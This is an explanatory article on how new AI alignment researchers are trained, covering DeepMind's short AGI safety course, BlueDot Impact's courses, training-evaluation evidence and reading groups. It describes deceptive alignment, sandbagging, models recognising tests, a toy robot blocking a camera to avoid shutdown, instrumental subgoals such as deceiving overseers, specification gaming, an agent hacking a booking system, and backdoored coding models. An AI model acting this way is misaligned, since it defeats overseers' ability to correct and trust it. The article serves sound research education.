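# How New AI Alignment Researchers Are Trained: Courses, Reading Groups, Starter Projects and the Evidence for Them

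## What a new alignment researcher has to learn

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also deals with accidents and deliberate misuse. Alignment researchers train language models and test how they behave, examine the activity inside neural networks, look for ways to supervise systems that work faster than people can follow, and develop theoretical arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. Some of the harms that most worry them have not happened, so they often have to study a stand-in and justify why it represents the real danger well enough.

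Some newcomers to alignment are also new to research. They may be students or recent graduates who have read about risks from AI for years but have never taken an experiment from a question to a written result. Others are experienced engineers or scientists who are new to safety. For example, someone may have spent ten years building the software that trains large models without having to explain how such a model might cause a catastrophe. A team that hires either kind of newcomer has to provide onboarding, meaning the training and support a new hire needs to do useful work independently.

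### Vocabulary, threat models, technical skill and taste

New researchers learn the vocabulary fastest. For example, a model is "sandbagging" if it deliberately does worse than it could on a test of its abilities. A newcomer can learn a few dozen terms like this in a week of reading.

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm, specific enough to guide research. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three Google DeepMind researchers (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), mentions a well-known one, in which a system feigns helpfulness while its developers test it and acts against them after release. In this threat model, training leaves the system with a goal that its designers did not intend. The system can tell a test from real use, and it works out that revealing the goal during a test would lead the developers to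 retrain it. It therefore behaves well until they deploy it, and then pursues the goal. A researcher can check each step, and a safeguard at any of them might prevent the harm. There is already evidence that systems can recognise tests. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that government-backed review, notes that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from deployment. The review also recommends threat modelling as a way to find vulnerabilities, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

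Technical skill is the ability to carry out the work. For example, a researcher might fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) and then fit a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is honest. An engineer from industry may well start with more of this skill than the people who run the onboarding.

Research taste is the judgment that guides open-ended research decisions, such as which problem, experiment or anomaly to pursue. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (colah, 2021) uses it to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. The broad sense fits daily work better, because a researcher may choose a problem only a few times a year but has to decide every week whether a strange result is worth another day of work. Part of taste is tacit knowledge, which skilled people use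 but can't put into words, and few senior researchers have time to mentor anyone.

People new to research usually lack technical skill and research taste, but they may know the threat models better than a colleague who has just left a software company. Experienced engineers have the skill, but they developed their taste on other problems. It will help them in alignment only if it transfers, meaning that they can apply what they learned in one setting to a different one. Every course also depends on transfer, because its students have to apply the lessons to research projects.

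### One proposed experiment

Suppose a team has built a deception detector, a method that flags when a model is deceiving someone. A colleague proposes testing it by fine-tuning a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, then checking whether the detector flags the wrong answers and passes the right ones. Two newcomers read the proposal, and both can define strategic deception, which Smith and colleagues describe as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome".

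The first newcomer likes the plan because it takes few resources and nobody could dispute which answers are false. The second asks what the model is doing when it answers Alice. The model may well be following a habit it learned in fine-tuning, without trying to make Alice believe anything. If so, the test wouldn't show whether a detector catches real scheming. A detector could pass by recognising the habit and still miss a model that schemes, or fail and still work well on one.

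Smith and colleagues make this objection more precise with a scale borrowed from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. Only the poker player's kind of deception matters for the threat model above, and from outside it can look just like the dog's. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what the target believes and watch what happens. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, that suggests habit. With a language model, the experimenter can vary the prompt so that deception would no longer benefit the model or fool the user, and see whether the answers change.

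The obvious repair is to drop the fine-tuning and put the model in a situation that tempts it to lie. This has troubles of its own. One prompt in MASK, a published benchmark of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who guards documents under the White House and has to answer the President about a breach. When Smith and colleagues ran it, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own ramrod posture and then assured the President that all was secure. MASK would count that as dishonest. It reads more like fiction, and an actor who speaks false lines on a stage is not deceiving the audience. Asked directly, the larger and newer models mostly rated such prompts as implausible, and Gemini often guessed that their writer was an AI safety researcher. (The question itself may have nudged the models towards doubt, as Smith and colleagues admit.)

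Prompts can also change what a model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. A researcher who scored "I am Qwen" as a lie would arguably be mislabelling an honest answer.

A detector tuned on simple cases might still work on serious ones. Smith and colleagues leave that open, and methods developed on easy problems have often carried over in machine learning. They argue that nobody can check without some examples of real strategic deception. So a sensible team might still run the Alice test to see whether its code works, as long as it did not present the result as evidence about scheming. The evaluations that Smith and colleagues criticise came from working researchers, so the second newcomer has spotted a problem that published researchers missed. The second newcomer found it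 by comparing the proposed experiment with the system the detector is for, and a better definition of deception would not have helped the first newcomer find it.

### Why judgment matters more in 2026

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detail. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of newly merged code above 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By October the share was 90%, according to the company's stock-market filing (Ducellier, 2026, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*). Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

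The change also affects alignment research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open safety problem of how far a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of the gap. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic regards humans as better, "for now", at making such choices and deciding which results to believe.

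It is hard to say how long "for now" will last. Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a better next step. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, but the sample consisted of human mistakes, so the comparison favors the model. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested taste directly by asking models which of two safety research proposals was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. The margins of error are wide because there were only 92 pairs. Still, a person who joins an alignment team today will write less code than a 2023 recruit did, and will spend more of the day deciding what the agents should try and whether to trust their results.

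### Kirkpatrick's four levels of evidence

To judge whether any training produces such people, one needs a yardstick. A widely used one goes back to Donald Kirkpatrick, who published four articles on the evaluation of training from November 1959. He wrote of reaction, learning, behaviour and results, and did not himself call them levels, as his son Jim and Wendy Kirkpatrick recall in a fiftieth-anniversary white paper (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick (2009), in *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels™*). The current definitions appear in Kirkpatrick Partners' *The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (2018). Put as questions, and applied to the newcomers above, they come to this:

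| Level | Question | What it might look like in an alignment team |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | Did participants find the training engaging and relevant? | A new hire gives a talk on deception nine out of ten |
| 2. Learning | Did they acquire the intended knowledge, skills and attitudes? | The hire defines strategic deception correctly in a quiz |
| 3. Behaviour | Do they apply it at work? | Months later, unprompted, the hire objects to the Alice experiment |
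| 4. Results | Did the outcomes that the training aimed at occur? | The team runs a better experiment and learns whether its detector works |

The current definition of the second level includes confidence and commitment, so a participant's own rating of how able they feel after a course belongs at that level and no higher. Transfer shows at the third level, which the reference publisher EBSCO lists as "transfer".

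Most evaluations of training don't get as far as behaviour or results. *An Introduction to The New World Kirkpatrick® Model* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2022) cites a 2009 industry report in which reaction was measured in some way at about 78% of training events, behaviour at 25% and results at 15%. This would matter less if good scores for reaction and learning predicted good ones for behaviour and results. The 2009 white paper reports a colleague's finding that reaction correlated with learning and behaviour with results, but that learning had no significant correlation with behaviour. That is thin evidence, since it is a summary without sample sizes from a firm that sells training in the method. But the same gap between learning and behaviour separates the two newcomers, who would have scored the same on the quiz.

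Taste becomes visible only at the third level. An examiner who hands over a flawed experiment and asks for the flaw has already done the hardest part, which is noticing that there is something to look for. At work, researchers have to notice this themselves, even when a respected colleague's proposal arrives among ten other messages and the easiest response is to say yes. Taste also shows in decisions that no quiz includes, such as giving up a project or continuing to pursue an odd result.

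A course could reasonably give newcomers the sort of test that Baig and colleagues gave to models, once before the course and once after. This would measure something, but experienced researchers often disagree about the answers. Those in the study agreed on only an estimated 53% of comparisons before they discussed the proposals. The 77% figure applies after discussion, and only to pairs on which the original raters felt confident and the scores were far apart. A trainee who does well on those pairs agrees with senior researchers about the clear cases. Senior researchers can share a blind spot, as the history of deception benchmarks suggests, and choosing between two finished proposals is only a small part of the job.

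Even evidence from the third and fourth levels does not by itself show that the training made a difference. A programme that admits only very promising people will see many of them do good research, and some would have done it anyway. Measuring the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened after training and what would have happened without it, takes a comparison group or something close to one, which the four levels do not require. In the 2009 paper, Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick advise trainers not to try to isolate the effect of training, on the grounds that managers and colleagues share the credit for what people do afterwards. That may be good enough for a company defending its training budget, but a laboratory that wants to know whether its course changed anyone's judgment would have to look at what similar hires did without it.

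## Google DeepMind's 75-minute course on AGI safety

Google DeepMind offers a public introductory course on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Victoria Krakovna (cited as Vika) and Rohin Shah, who heads the company's AGI Safety and Alignment team, announced it for people who "have only an hour to spare" in *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*, published on 14 February 2025 (Vika and Shah, 2025).

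The course consists of short recorded talks, a slide deck and an exercise workbook. Krakovna and Shah put the total at 75 minutes, though the times they list for the individual items add up to 77:

| Part | Talks (minutes) | Exercises (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 4 | 0 |
| The alignment problem | 22 | 6 |
| The technical approach | 27 | 0 |
| The governance approach | 18 | 0 |

Both exercises are in the part on the alignment problem. After that, participants only listen for 45 minutes.

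### From capable systems to instrumental subgoals

The argument opens with a five-minute talk on the path to superhuman capabilities. The team published its fuller reasoning that April in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). They see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI at the human level if developers continue with current methods, and they find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030. Even AI that only matched people could do things people can't, because developers could run huge numbers of copies at high speed. People would then have to supervise systems whose work they couldn't fully check.

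The next talk is about deliberate planning. Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook* illustrates this with a very short program that goes through every possible plan P, predicts its consequences C, scores them with a metric M, and executes the plan whose consequences score highest.

They apply the idea to a robot in a toy world, taken from Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem*. The designers want the robot to push one box into a hole, but its metric gives it a point for every box. As a precaution, a security camera triggers a shutdown as soon as it records a box going in. With four boxes, pushing them in while the camera is watching earns one point. If the robot first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in the other three and earn three points, so the program selects that plan. Nobody gave the robot a goal of evading supervision, and the example involves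 no machine learning.

Blocking the camera is an instrumental subgoal, which a system pursues because it helps with whatever else the system is trying to do. Shah and Krakovna list six: staying in operation, preventing anyone from changing the system's goal, gaining resources and power, becoming more capable, tricking people into thinking it is helping them, and overcoming their ability to stop it. Participants then get three minutes to invent their own example, with an environment, a desired task and a misaligned goal. The workbook suggests chatbots or recommender engines that plan for clicks. A participant might imagine a video service that wants satisfied viewers but scores its recommender on clicks. Viewers who switch off notifications click less, so a recommender that plans well would make that setting hard to find.

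The robot example supports the claim that if a system plans well towards the wrong metric, it will tend to evade control. An experienced engineer may object that no language model works through every possible plan. Shah and colleagues nonetheless think it very likely that models will develop some ability to plan as they run, because planning could be an efficient way to predict text or pursue goals. The example can't show whether training would give a system the wrong goal. The course's longest talk, at ten minutes, covers that question.

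### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

Specification gaming occurs when the designers' specification is flawed, for instance because the reward function or the training data create an incentive that they did not intend. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. In the second exercise, participants have three minutes to classify four real failures. Shah and Krakovna give them two criteria, along with a third category for systems that simply stop performing well:

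| Kind of failure | Was the data or reward used in training wrong? | Does the system pursue some goal competently? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | No | Yes |
| Capability misgeneralization | No | No |

In one of the four cases, the designers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for getting the bottom face of the red block above a certain height. The agent flipped the red block over instead. This is specification gaming, because the agent acted competently but the designers rewarded the wrong thing.

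Another case is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in a helpful, honest and harmless way. When a user asked how to break into a neighbour's house, it gave detailed instructions. The model was clearly competent, so whether this is specification gaming or goal misgeneralization depends on the training data. If the people rating its answers had rewarded replies like this one, it would be specification gaming. If they had rewarded only acceptable replies, mostly to harmless requests, the data would have fitted both "follow the instruction" and "follow the instruction unless it would hurt someone". The model would then have learned the first, which would be goal misgeneralization. The quiz doesn't describe the training data, but it does let participants choose "It depends", and the workbook doesn't include answers.

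The same behaviour can belong in either category, depending on how the system was trained. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that, when asked to buy cinema tickets, hacks the booking system to get seats that other people already have. To classify that failure, developers would need to know whether training had ever rewarded something similar. The distinction matters because the fixes differ. Developers need to judge the system's outputs better if the reward was bad, or train it on a wider range of situations if the goal misgeneralized.

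### Informed oversight

The guiding principle of the team's technical approach is informed oversight, which Vika and Shah describe as "knowing what the AI system knows". Shah and colleagues argue that overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system knew when it produced an output and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output. They use "know" very broadly. For example, a model that screens loan applications might mark down members of a minority without being able to explain that it does so. If a probe could detect this in the model's internal activity, the model would count as knowing it.

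The principle doesn't cover accidents. Suppose an AI system designs a new compound without foreseeing its destructive properties. Overseers who knew everything the system knew wouldn't foresee them either. Shah and colleagues class such cases as mistakes, which call for other precautions.

The course then covers five components in 23 minutes. Amplified oversight aims to meet the principle for one output at a time. For example, a lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly judge a flaw that a second AI system had found in a few lines. In debate, the version the team favours, two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one, which researchers have yet to establish. Experimental results so far are mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that when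 the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak model directly.

Examining every output like this would take too many resources, so robust training and monitoring extend the oversight with AI judges that need fewer. Developers' main remedy for goal misgeneralization is to search during training for unusual inputs on which the model behaves badly and train it on those. After release, a monitor that takes few resources to run lets harmless actions through and passes doubtful ones to a monitor that takes more. The monitor might itself be misaligned and fail to report another system's bad behaviour. Developers can test for that by inserting synthetic failures that it can't distinguish from real ones.

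Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could let overseers find out what information a model has without relying on its own reports. They might check whether the reasons it gives match the computation that produced its answer. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues thought the field was not yet advanced enough to do this.

Safer design patterns make a system's knowledge easier to access or reduce its incentive to hide anything. Developers can have a model reason in readable text or consult the user before doing something irreversible. They can also shorten the period over which training rewards it, so that a coding agent gains nothing by writing weak tests now and exploiting them later. All of these can make the system slower, less capable or more frustrating to use.

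Alignment stress tests look for failures in the assumptions behind the rest of the approach. For example, Hubinger and colleagues trained coding models to insert security flaws whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the models still inserted them after standard safety training. A developer therefore can't assume that such training removes a hidden behaviour. Shah and colleagues don't know whether informed oversight will work in practice, and describe their whole approach as a research agenda.

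### What the longer paper adds

The April 2025 paper runs to more than 100 pages. It covers several subjects that the course outline doesn't list separately, such as protecting a model's weights from thieves and building safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. But the course spends 18 minutes on governance, including institutional approaches to safety, whereas Shah and colleagues call governance half of the picture and mostly leave it out.

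For someone learning to choose research, the most useful addition is probably the explanation of why the team chose these components, because the list alone doesn't show which of them depend on the team's assumptions. Because powerful AI might arrive soon, Shah and colleagues prefer methods that developers can quickly add to current training. They also assume that capabilities won't jump far ahead of gradual increases in computing power and research effort, so they plan for the next few generations of models and leave still more capable systems for later. If either assumption changed, some of the priorities should change too. They name agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) and formal methods as worthwhile longer-term bets but don't pursue them in the paper.

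The paper is also more specific about uncertainty. Its main concern is deceptive alignment, its name for the threat model in which a system feigns helpfulness during testing. It traces this to a combination of specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and planning. It describes specification gaming as very common, but puts the chance that misgeneralization produces undesirable long-term goals anywhere from "very unlikely to plausible" and reports no example of this as of its writing. This shows readers which step is weakest, and so where an experiment would teach the most.

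The course presents one laboratory's approach, and other researchers would describe the field differently. Shah and colleagues emphasize robust training, monitoring and security more than Anthropic had. They treat automating alignment research as a way to speed up the work, whereas OpenAI had made it the focus. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that the paper was an "admirable effort" but that "much more is needed".

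Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still recommend the paper as the best account of the team's overall vision, and BlueDot lists it among the readings for *Unit 2* of a longer discussion course. But the team's daily work now concentrates more on getting safety measures into production. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Shah said that a model like Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can interfere with others that nobody had thought about. The course outline doesn't cover this, so a new hire would probably have to learn it on the job.

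### Who the course is for, and what it can teach

Vika and Shah address the course to "students, researchers and professionals". They end by inviting anyone excited by it to apply for research scientist and research engineer jobs, with a deadline two weeks away, so the course was partly a recruitment tool. Dragan and colleagues name the same audience in the company's post about the April paper. None of them mentions new hires, and nothing in the course materials or the company's post establishes that DeepMind uses the course for onboarding. The workbook's slides carry the footer "Confidential - Google DeepMind", which might hint at internal use but could just as easily come from a company template.

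They contain no learning results either. Krakovna and Shah could hardly have had any on the day they announced the course, but Dragan and colleagues, writing two months later, also give no quiz scores, completion figures or follow-up. There are therefore no results to place on any of Kirkpatrick's four levels.

We can therefore only guess from the course's design what it can teach. In 75 minutes, an engineer who already trains models could plausibly learn the main terms, see how the parts of the agenda fit together, and sort simple failures into the right categories. But the quiz allows only 45 seconds for each case, and without printed answers, a participant working alone may never discover a mistake. Inventing an example of an instrumental subgoal is closer to research because it requires building a small threat model, but participants get only three minutes and no feedback.

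The principle of informed oversight could help a newcomer assess the experiment in which a model gives wrong answers to Alice. A newcomer who applied it would ask what the model knows when it answers her, which is close to the question that exposed the flaw. The exercises give no practice in making that connection, because they tell participants in advance what kind of problem to look for. A team that used the course for onboarding could add some practice with little effort. A colleague could review the new hire's answers, then give them a proposal the team is considering and ask whether it should go ahead.

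## BlueDot Impact's discussion courses

Someone who does DeepMind's exercises alone has nobody to point out mistakes. A cohort course is meant to fix this by having a small group meet on a fixed schedule to discuss the material. The start-up BlueDot Impact says in *About us* that more than 10,000 people have taken its free cohort courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Its staff have also published some evidence about what their students learned and did afterwards, though the most detailed evidence dates from 2024.

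### From a Cambridge reading group to a 30-hour course

In 2020, the only regular activity in Cambridge, England, for people interested in AI safety was a group that discussed papers and blog posts. Newcomers tended to get lost in the discussion and not return, while regular members kept explaining the same basic ideas. Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at the university, offered to put together a curriculum to prepare people to take part.

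Ngo and another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, tried out the course from January to March 2021 on leaders of AI safety groups from around the world, who could then teach it. That summer Dewi Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive, expected about 50 applications for an online version and received more than 250. Erwan's team accepted 168 people and put them in groups of about five. Each week for seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and met with a facilitator for an hour and a half. They could then spend another four weeks on their own project. The course became known as AGI Safety Fundamentals. In 2022, the team that had run the early rounds founded BlueDot Impact to concentrate on courses.

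The first half of Ngo's early 2022 curriculum explained why people worry about AGI, and the second half covered proposed technical solutions. The core readings for the week on threat models included Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, which describes two ways that misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe.

BlueDot Impact's current course, *Technical AI Safety*, takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, students read and write for two to three hours and then join a two-hour video call with about eight peers and a facilitator. According to the outline in *Unit 1*, the course starts with the technical challenge. The next four units cover training safer models, testing for danger, understanding how models work and limiting the harm they can do. In the last unit, students choose a focus, write a one-page plan and look at jobs and fellowships.

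Techniques therefore take up a larger share of the course than before. BlueDot Impact now lists *What failure looks like* as optional, and few of the students its staff interviewed in 2024 did the optional readings. The main readings still explain why alignment could be hard, and BlueDot strongly recommends taking its AGI Strategy course first, so many students probably arrive with some idea of the threat models. A team that relied on the technical course alone might want to make *What failure looks like* compulsory again.

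### One unit, from reading to discussion

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, written for facilitators of the March 2024 course, schedules every activity to the minute. The unit "What is AI safety?" shows how the activities fit together.

Before the session, students spend two to three hours on readings and written exercises. In one exercise, each student researches a real case of misalignment and decides whether it was outer or inner. DeepMind's course draws roughly the same distinction between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization.

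The session lasts 110 minutes. Students start by writing down what they found unclear in the readings, and they discuss the main questions as a group. They then vote on six statements, including "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs", and talk in pairs for ten minutes to find out which beliefs explain their different votes. One student might agree with that statement because they assume developers will be able to tell good AIs from bad ones, while their partner might doubt that developers will be able to. The group then compares what the pairs found.

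After a break, the students pair up and teach each other their cases. Each student has seven minutes to explain from memory what the designers wanted, what the system did, and which kind of misalignment it was and why. The partner asks questions until they could explain the case themselves. The facilitator then asks a few people to present the case they just heard to the whole group. A student who has misunderstood something is quite likely to find out, because the partner may have to repeat the explanation in front of everyone.

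In 2021, facilitators rarely asked about the written exercises, so many students skipped them or saw little use in them. The organisers learned that such exercises fail if nothing else in the course depends on them. In the 2024 design, a student who skips the exercise has no case to teach. Even so, one student told BlueDot's staff that others in the group sometimes hadn't researched their cases very deeply.

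### What discussion adds to reading

In May 2023 Clifford started a forum thread for people who had taken the course. One reported knowing "the vocabulary, main threat scenarios, and rough approaches to solving the problem", and feeling more confident about asking questions of people who knew more. This participant credited the course readings and some other reading, and regretted not having been more active in discussion. Another valued the sessions because someone could correct them when they misused terms, which showed them gaps they hadn't known about and could then work on.

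BlueDot Impact's *Alignment participant user interviews*, with people from the June 2024 course, contain similar remarks. One student compared the readings to vocabulary lists in a foreign language, which are little use until you try to speak. Others found during discussion that they understood the material less well than they had thought. Most had asked an AI model to explain difficult papers, and some learned only in the session that the model had made things up.

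The interviewers also asked students to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The students had studied it about eight weeks earlier, and most gave an accurate but vague account. They knew that people tend to reward answers that look right or feel nice, and that this can teach a model to flatter or deceive. Few could describe how developers train a separate reward model to predict the ratings and then use its scores to train the main model. This is good recall for people with busy jobs, but someone investigating why a model had learned to flatter would need to know about the reward model. The results may be too favourable, because everyone interviewed had completed the main part of the course, and none of the dropouts whom BlueDot invited replied.

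A discussion group can get people to do the reading, correct their mistakes and expose them to disagreement. Many participants valued the push to do the reading, and a software engineer who took the current course wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the schedule helped during a busy few weeks. A deadline without discussion might achieve much of that. A group can correct a mistake only if someone in it knows the answer, and some students found working in pairs less helpful on very technical topics because neither partner might know it. Medical educators have run trials of discussion groups, but BlueDot has not published a comparison of students who discussed the readings with people who only read them.

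Two people in Clifford's thread wanted more disagreement in the readings. One wished for more counterarguments to the classic case for AI risk. The other had hoped for arguments on both sides and found few, so the course "didn't change my mind much". Researchers who have never seen a good objection to a threat model will find it harder to tell which of its steps an experiment should test.

The software engineer reported that the unit on interpretability led them to start their own interpretability project. This is a change in behaviour, the third of Kirkpatrick's levels, though the evidence is one person's report. The change was also in their choice of topic, and a newcomer can pick a promising topic and still design a poor experiment.

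### Research taste in the June 2024 course

The best evidence on whether the course improves judgment comes from *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024). Adam Jones, a technical AI safety specialist at BlueDot, used interviews, conversations with facilitators, and the projects students did after the discussion sessions to assess what students had gained.

Jones judged that students picked up knowledge "very well". Their research taste, which Jones defines as the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, mostly went from "poor" to "okay". Jones thought a template for project proposals had helped a good deal, and several students told the interviewers that filling it in had led them to new and better ideas. But a template supplies questions that a researcher with good taste would ask unprompted, so a better project doesn't prove that the student could now spot a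 weak idea without the template.

The numbers for projects improved as well:

| Course | Participants who submitted a project | Submissions rated high-quality |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 17% | Not given |
| March 2024 | 36% | 42% |
| June 2024 | 50% | 56% |

By these figures, 28% of the June participants produced a high-quality project, up from 15% in March. The rise in submissions is easy to believe, since BlueDot had kept students in the same groups and given them more structure. The rise in quality is less certain because BlueDot formally recruited judges for the first time in June, having previously relied on its staff, facilitators and contacts. Half the students submitted nothing, so they had no finished project from which to judge their taste.

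Jones also reports that students commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, and blames the unit on what alignment is. Jones thinks this gap in understanding makes it harder for them to develop taste, because someone who knows which problem they want to solve can ask whether an idea would help solve it, much as the second newcomer in the Alice example did. If Jones is right, a course that cuts back on threat models to make room for techniques may also weaken its students' judgment.

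Students had about 20 hours for their projects, and some found this too little. Many got stuck on the engineering and wanted more technical guidance. BlueDot has since moved the project into a separate follow-up, the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. Participants spend 25 hours extending a paper or improving research code, and they publish the result. They meet an expert and about eight peers for an hour each week. The expert helps them choose the project's scope and refine the idea, which is closer to teaching taste than anything in the discussion units. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR, which evaluates AI models, and fixed problems in TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability. But students have to apply for the sprint, so someone can finish the main course having written only a one-page plan.

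### What happened to the 2022 students

BlueDot's staff also tried to find out whether the course brings people into the field. For the 2022 course, they accepted 342 people from 450 applications, at a cost of £440 per student. From the CVs, LinkedIn profiles and career plans in the applications, they estimated that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they searched for each person's online profiles, websites and blog posts, and sent a survey. They found 123 working on AI safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

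Of these 105 people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The organisers credit the course with speeding them up, based on their survey answers. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career and had either planned a different one or made no plans. The organisers compared those plans with what the 20 went on to do, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not have been working in AI safety without the course. However, their closing summary counts all 20 as people who would not have been.

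The reasoning is partly sound. Applicants to an AI safety course have an incentive to sound keen, so someone who expressed no interest probably didn't have firm plans. But a plan from January 2022 is a poor guide to what a person would have done over the next two years. ChatGPT came out that November, public interest in AI grew sharply, and some people who had never considered the field would have entered it without the course. The survey can't settle this, because nobody can observe what participants would have done otherwise, and those who now like their jobs may give the course too much credit. The organisers don't report how many of the 20 answered.

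In the 2022 data, the organisers also counted all 123 people they had accepted, some of whom may have dropped out after a week. They mostly didn't know who had attended or done the readings, so it's impossible to check whether people who took more of the course were more likely to enter the field. The 108 applicants who didn't get a place would have made a useful comparison, especially those who came close, but the organisers didn't follow them up.

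The course may still have been worthwhile. At £440 each, the 342 places cost about £150,000, or roughly £7,500 for every additional person if the figure of 20 is right. If the true number were five, the cost per additional person would be about £30,000. That could be a good use of money if those five did valuable work, but the follow-up doesn't assess their work.

### The claim that 25% of graduates land impactful roles

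BlueDot Impact now advertises that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. It gives no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method, as Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, pointed out in an audit of such programmes. Next to the older follow-up, it is clear how much is missing:

| | 2022 follow-up | Current claim |
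|---|---|---|
| People counted | All 342 accepted | "Graduates", number not given |
| Outcome | Roughly full-time work on AI safety | "Impactful roles", not defined |
| Time allowed | About two years | Six months |
| People already in the field | 18, subtracted from the total | Not stated |
| Method | Applications, online search and survey | Not published |

The 25% may include people who took a course on biosecurity, or who moved from one safety job to another. It may also leave out many who started a course and never finished. A reader therefore can't tell whether BlueDot's results have improved or worsened since 2022.

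In 2025 BlueDot Impact reported that it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 graduates worked in high-impact jobs. On the page for its current technical course, it reports more than 10,000 people trained, with "100s now working on making AI go well". The two job figures may count different kinds of job, but BlueDot hasn't published definitions that would confirm this.

### Whether employers use the course for onboarding

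Many people who have taken BlueDot's courses now work at AI laboratories. BlueDot lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among their employers, and Jones has since moved to Anthropic. Some graduates say that the course helped them. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Operations Bootcamp* quotes Constantin Weisser, a founding engineer at the AI company Haize Labs, as saying that it played a crucial role in a successful application to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with research mentors. BlueDot describes its work as a talent pipeline and introduces promising students to hiring managers. This evidence is about how people get hired, not how laboratories train them afterward.

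Other people take the course while working. One student interviewed in 2024 had agreed with a manager to spend a day a week on it as professional development. A policy analyst found the course very helpful for work in a field where misinformation is common. These people chose the course themselves, and BlueDot doesn't name their employers.

There is no public record of an employer assigning the course to new hires. The closest documented case is MATS, a fellowship, which told applicants that anyone accepted without having taken BlueDot's alignment course should complete it before the training phase began. This prepared fellows for supervised research rather than a job, but the purpose was similar. Mentors could assume that fellows had a common background.

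In the introduction to its reading list on strategy, MATS expected fellows to get better at choosing research directions mostly through "repeated practice, ideally with high-quality feedback" from a mentor or peers. It didn't expect the course to teach them this skill. A laboratory that assigned the course for the same reason would still have to provide the practice.

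## Reading groups and internal seminars, with evidence from medical journal clubs

A newcomer could get some of that practice in the meetings a research team already holds. The team might discuss a new paper every week, have a colleague present unfinished work, invite an outside speaker, or ask for written criticism of an experiment plan. Newcomers can read in a paper what researchers eventually did and found, but in a meeting they can also watch colleagues disagree about what to do next, and sometimes see them abandon a project that outsiders will never hear about.

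Laboratories have published very little about their meetings, and no public trial has tested whether such meetings improve an alignment researcher's judgment. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where doctors have met in journal clubs to discuss research papers for about 150 years, and several randomised trials have measured what the members learn.

### What each format shows a newcomer

In a paper reading group, one person usually presents and the rest ask questions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, divides its hour-long sessions into 40 minutes of presentation with short questions and 20 minutes of longer discussion. It invites outsiders to present their own work and doesn't ask for slides, so that talks are easier to prepare.

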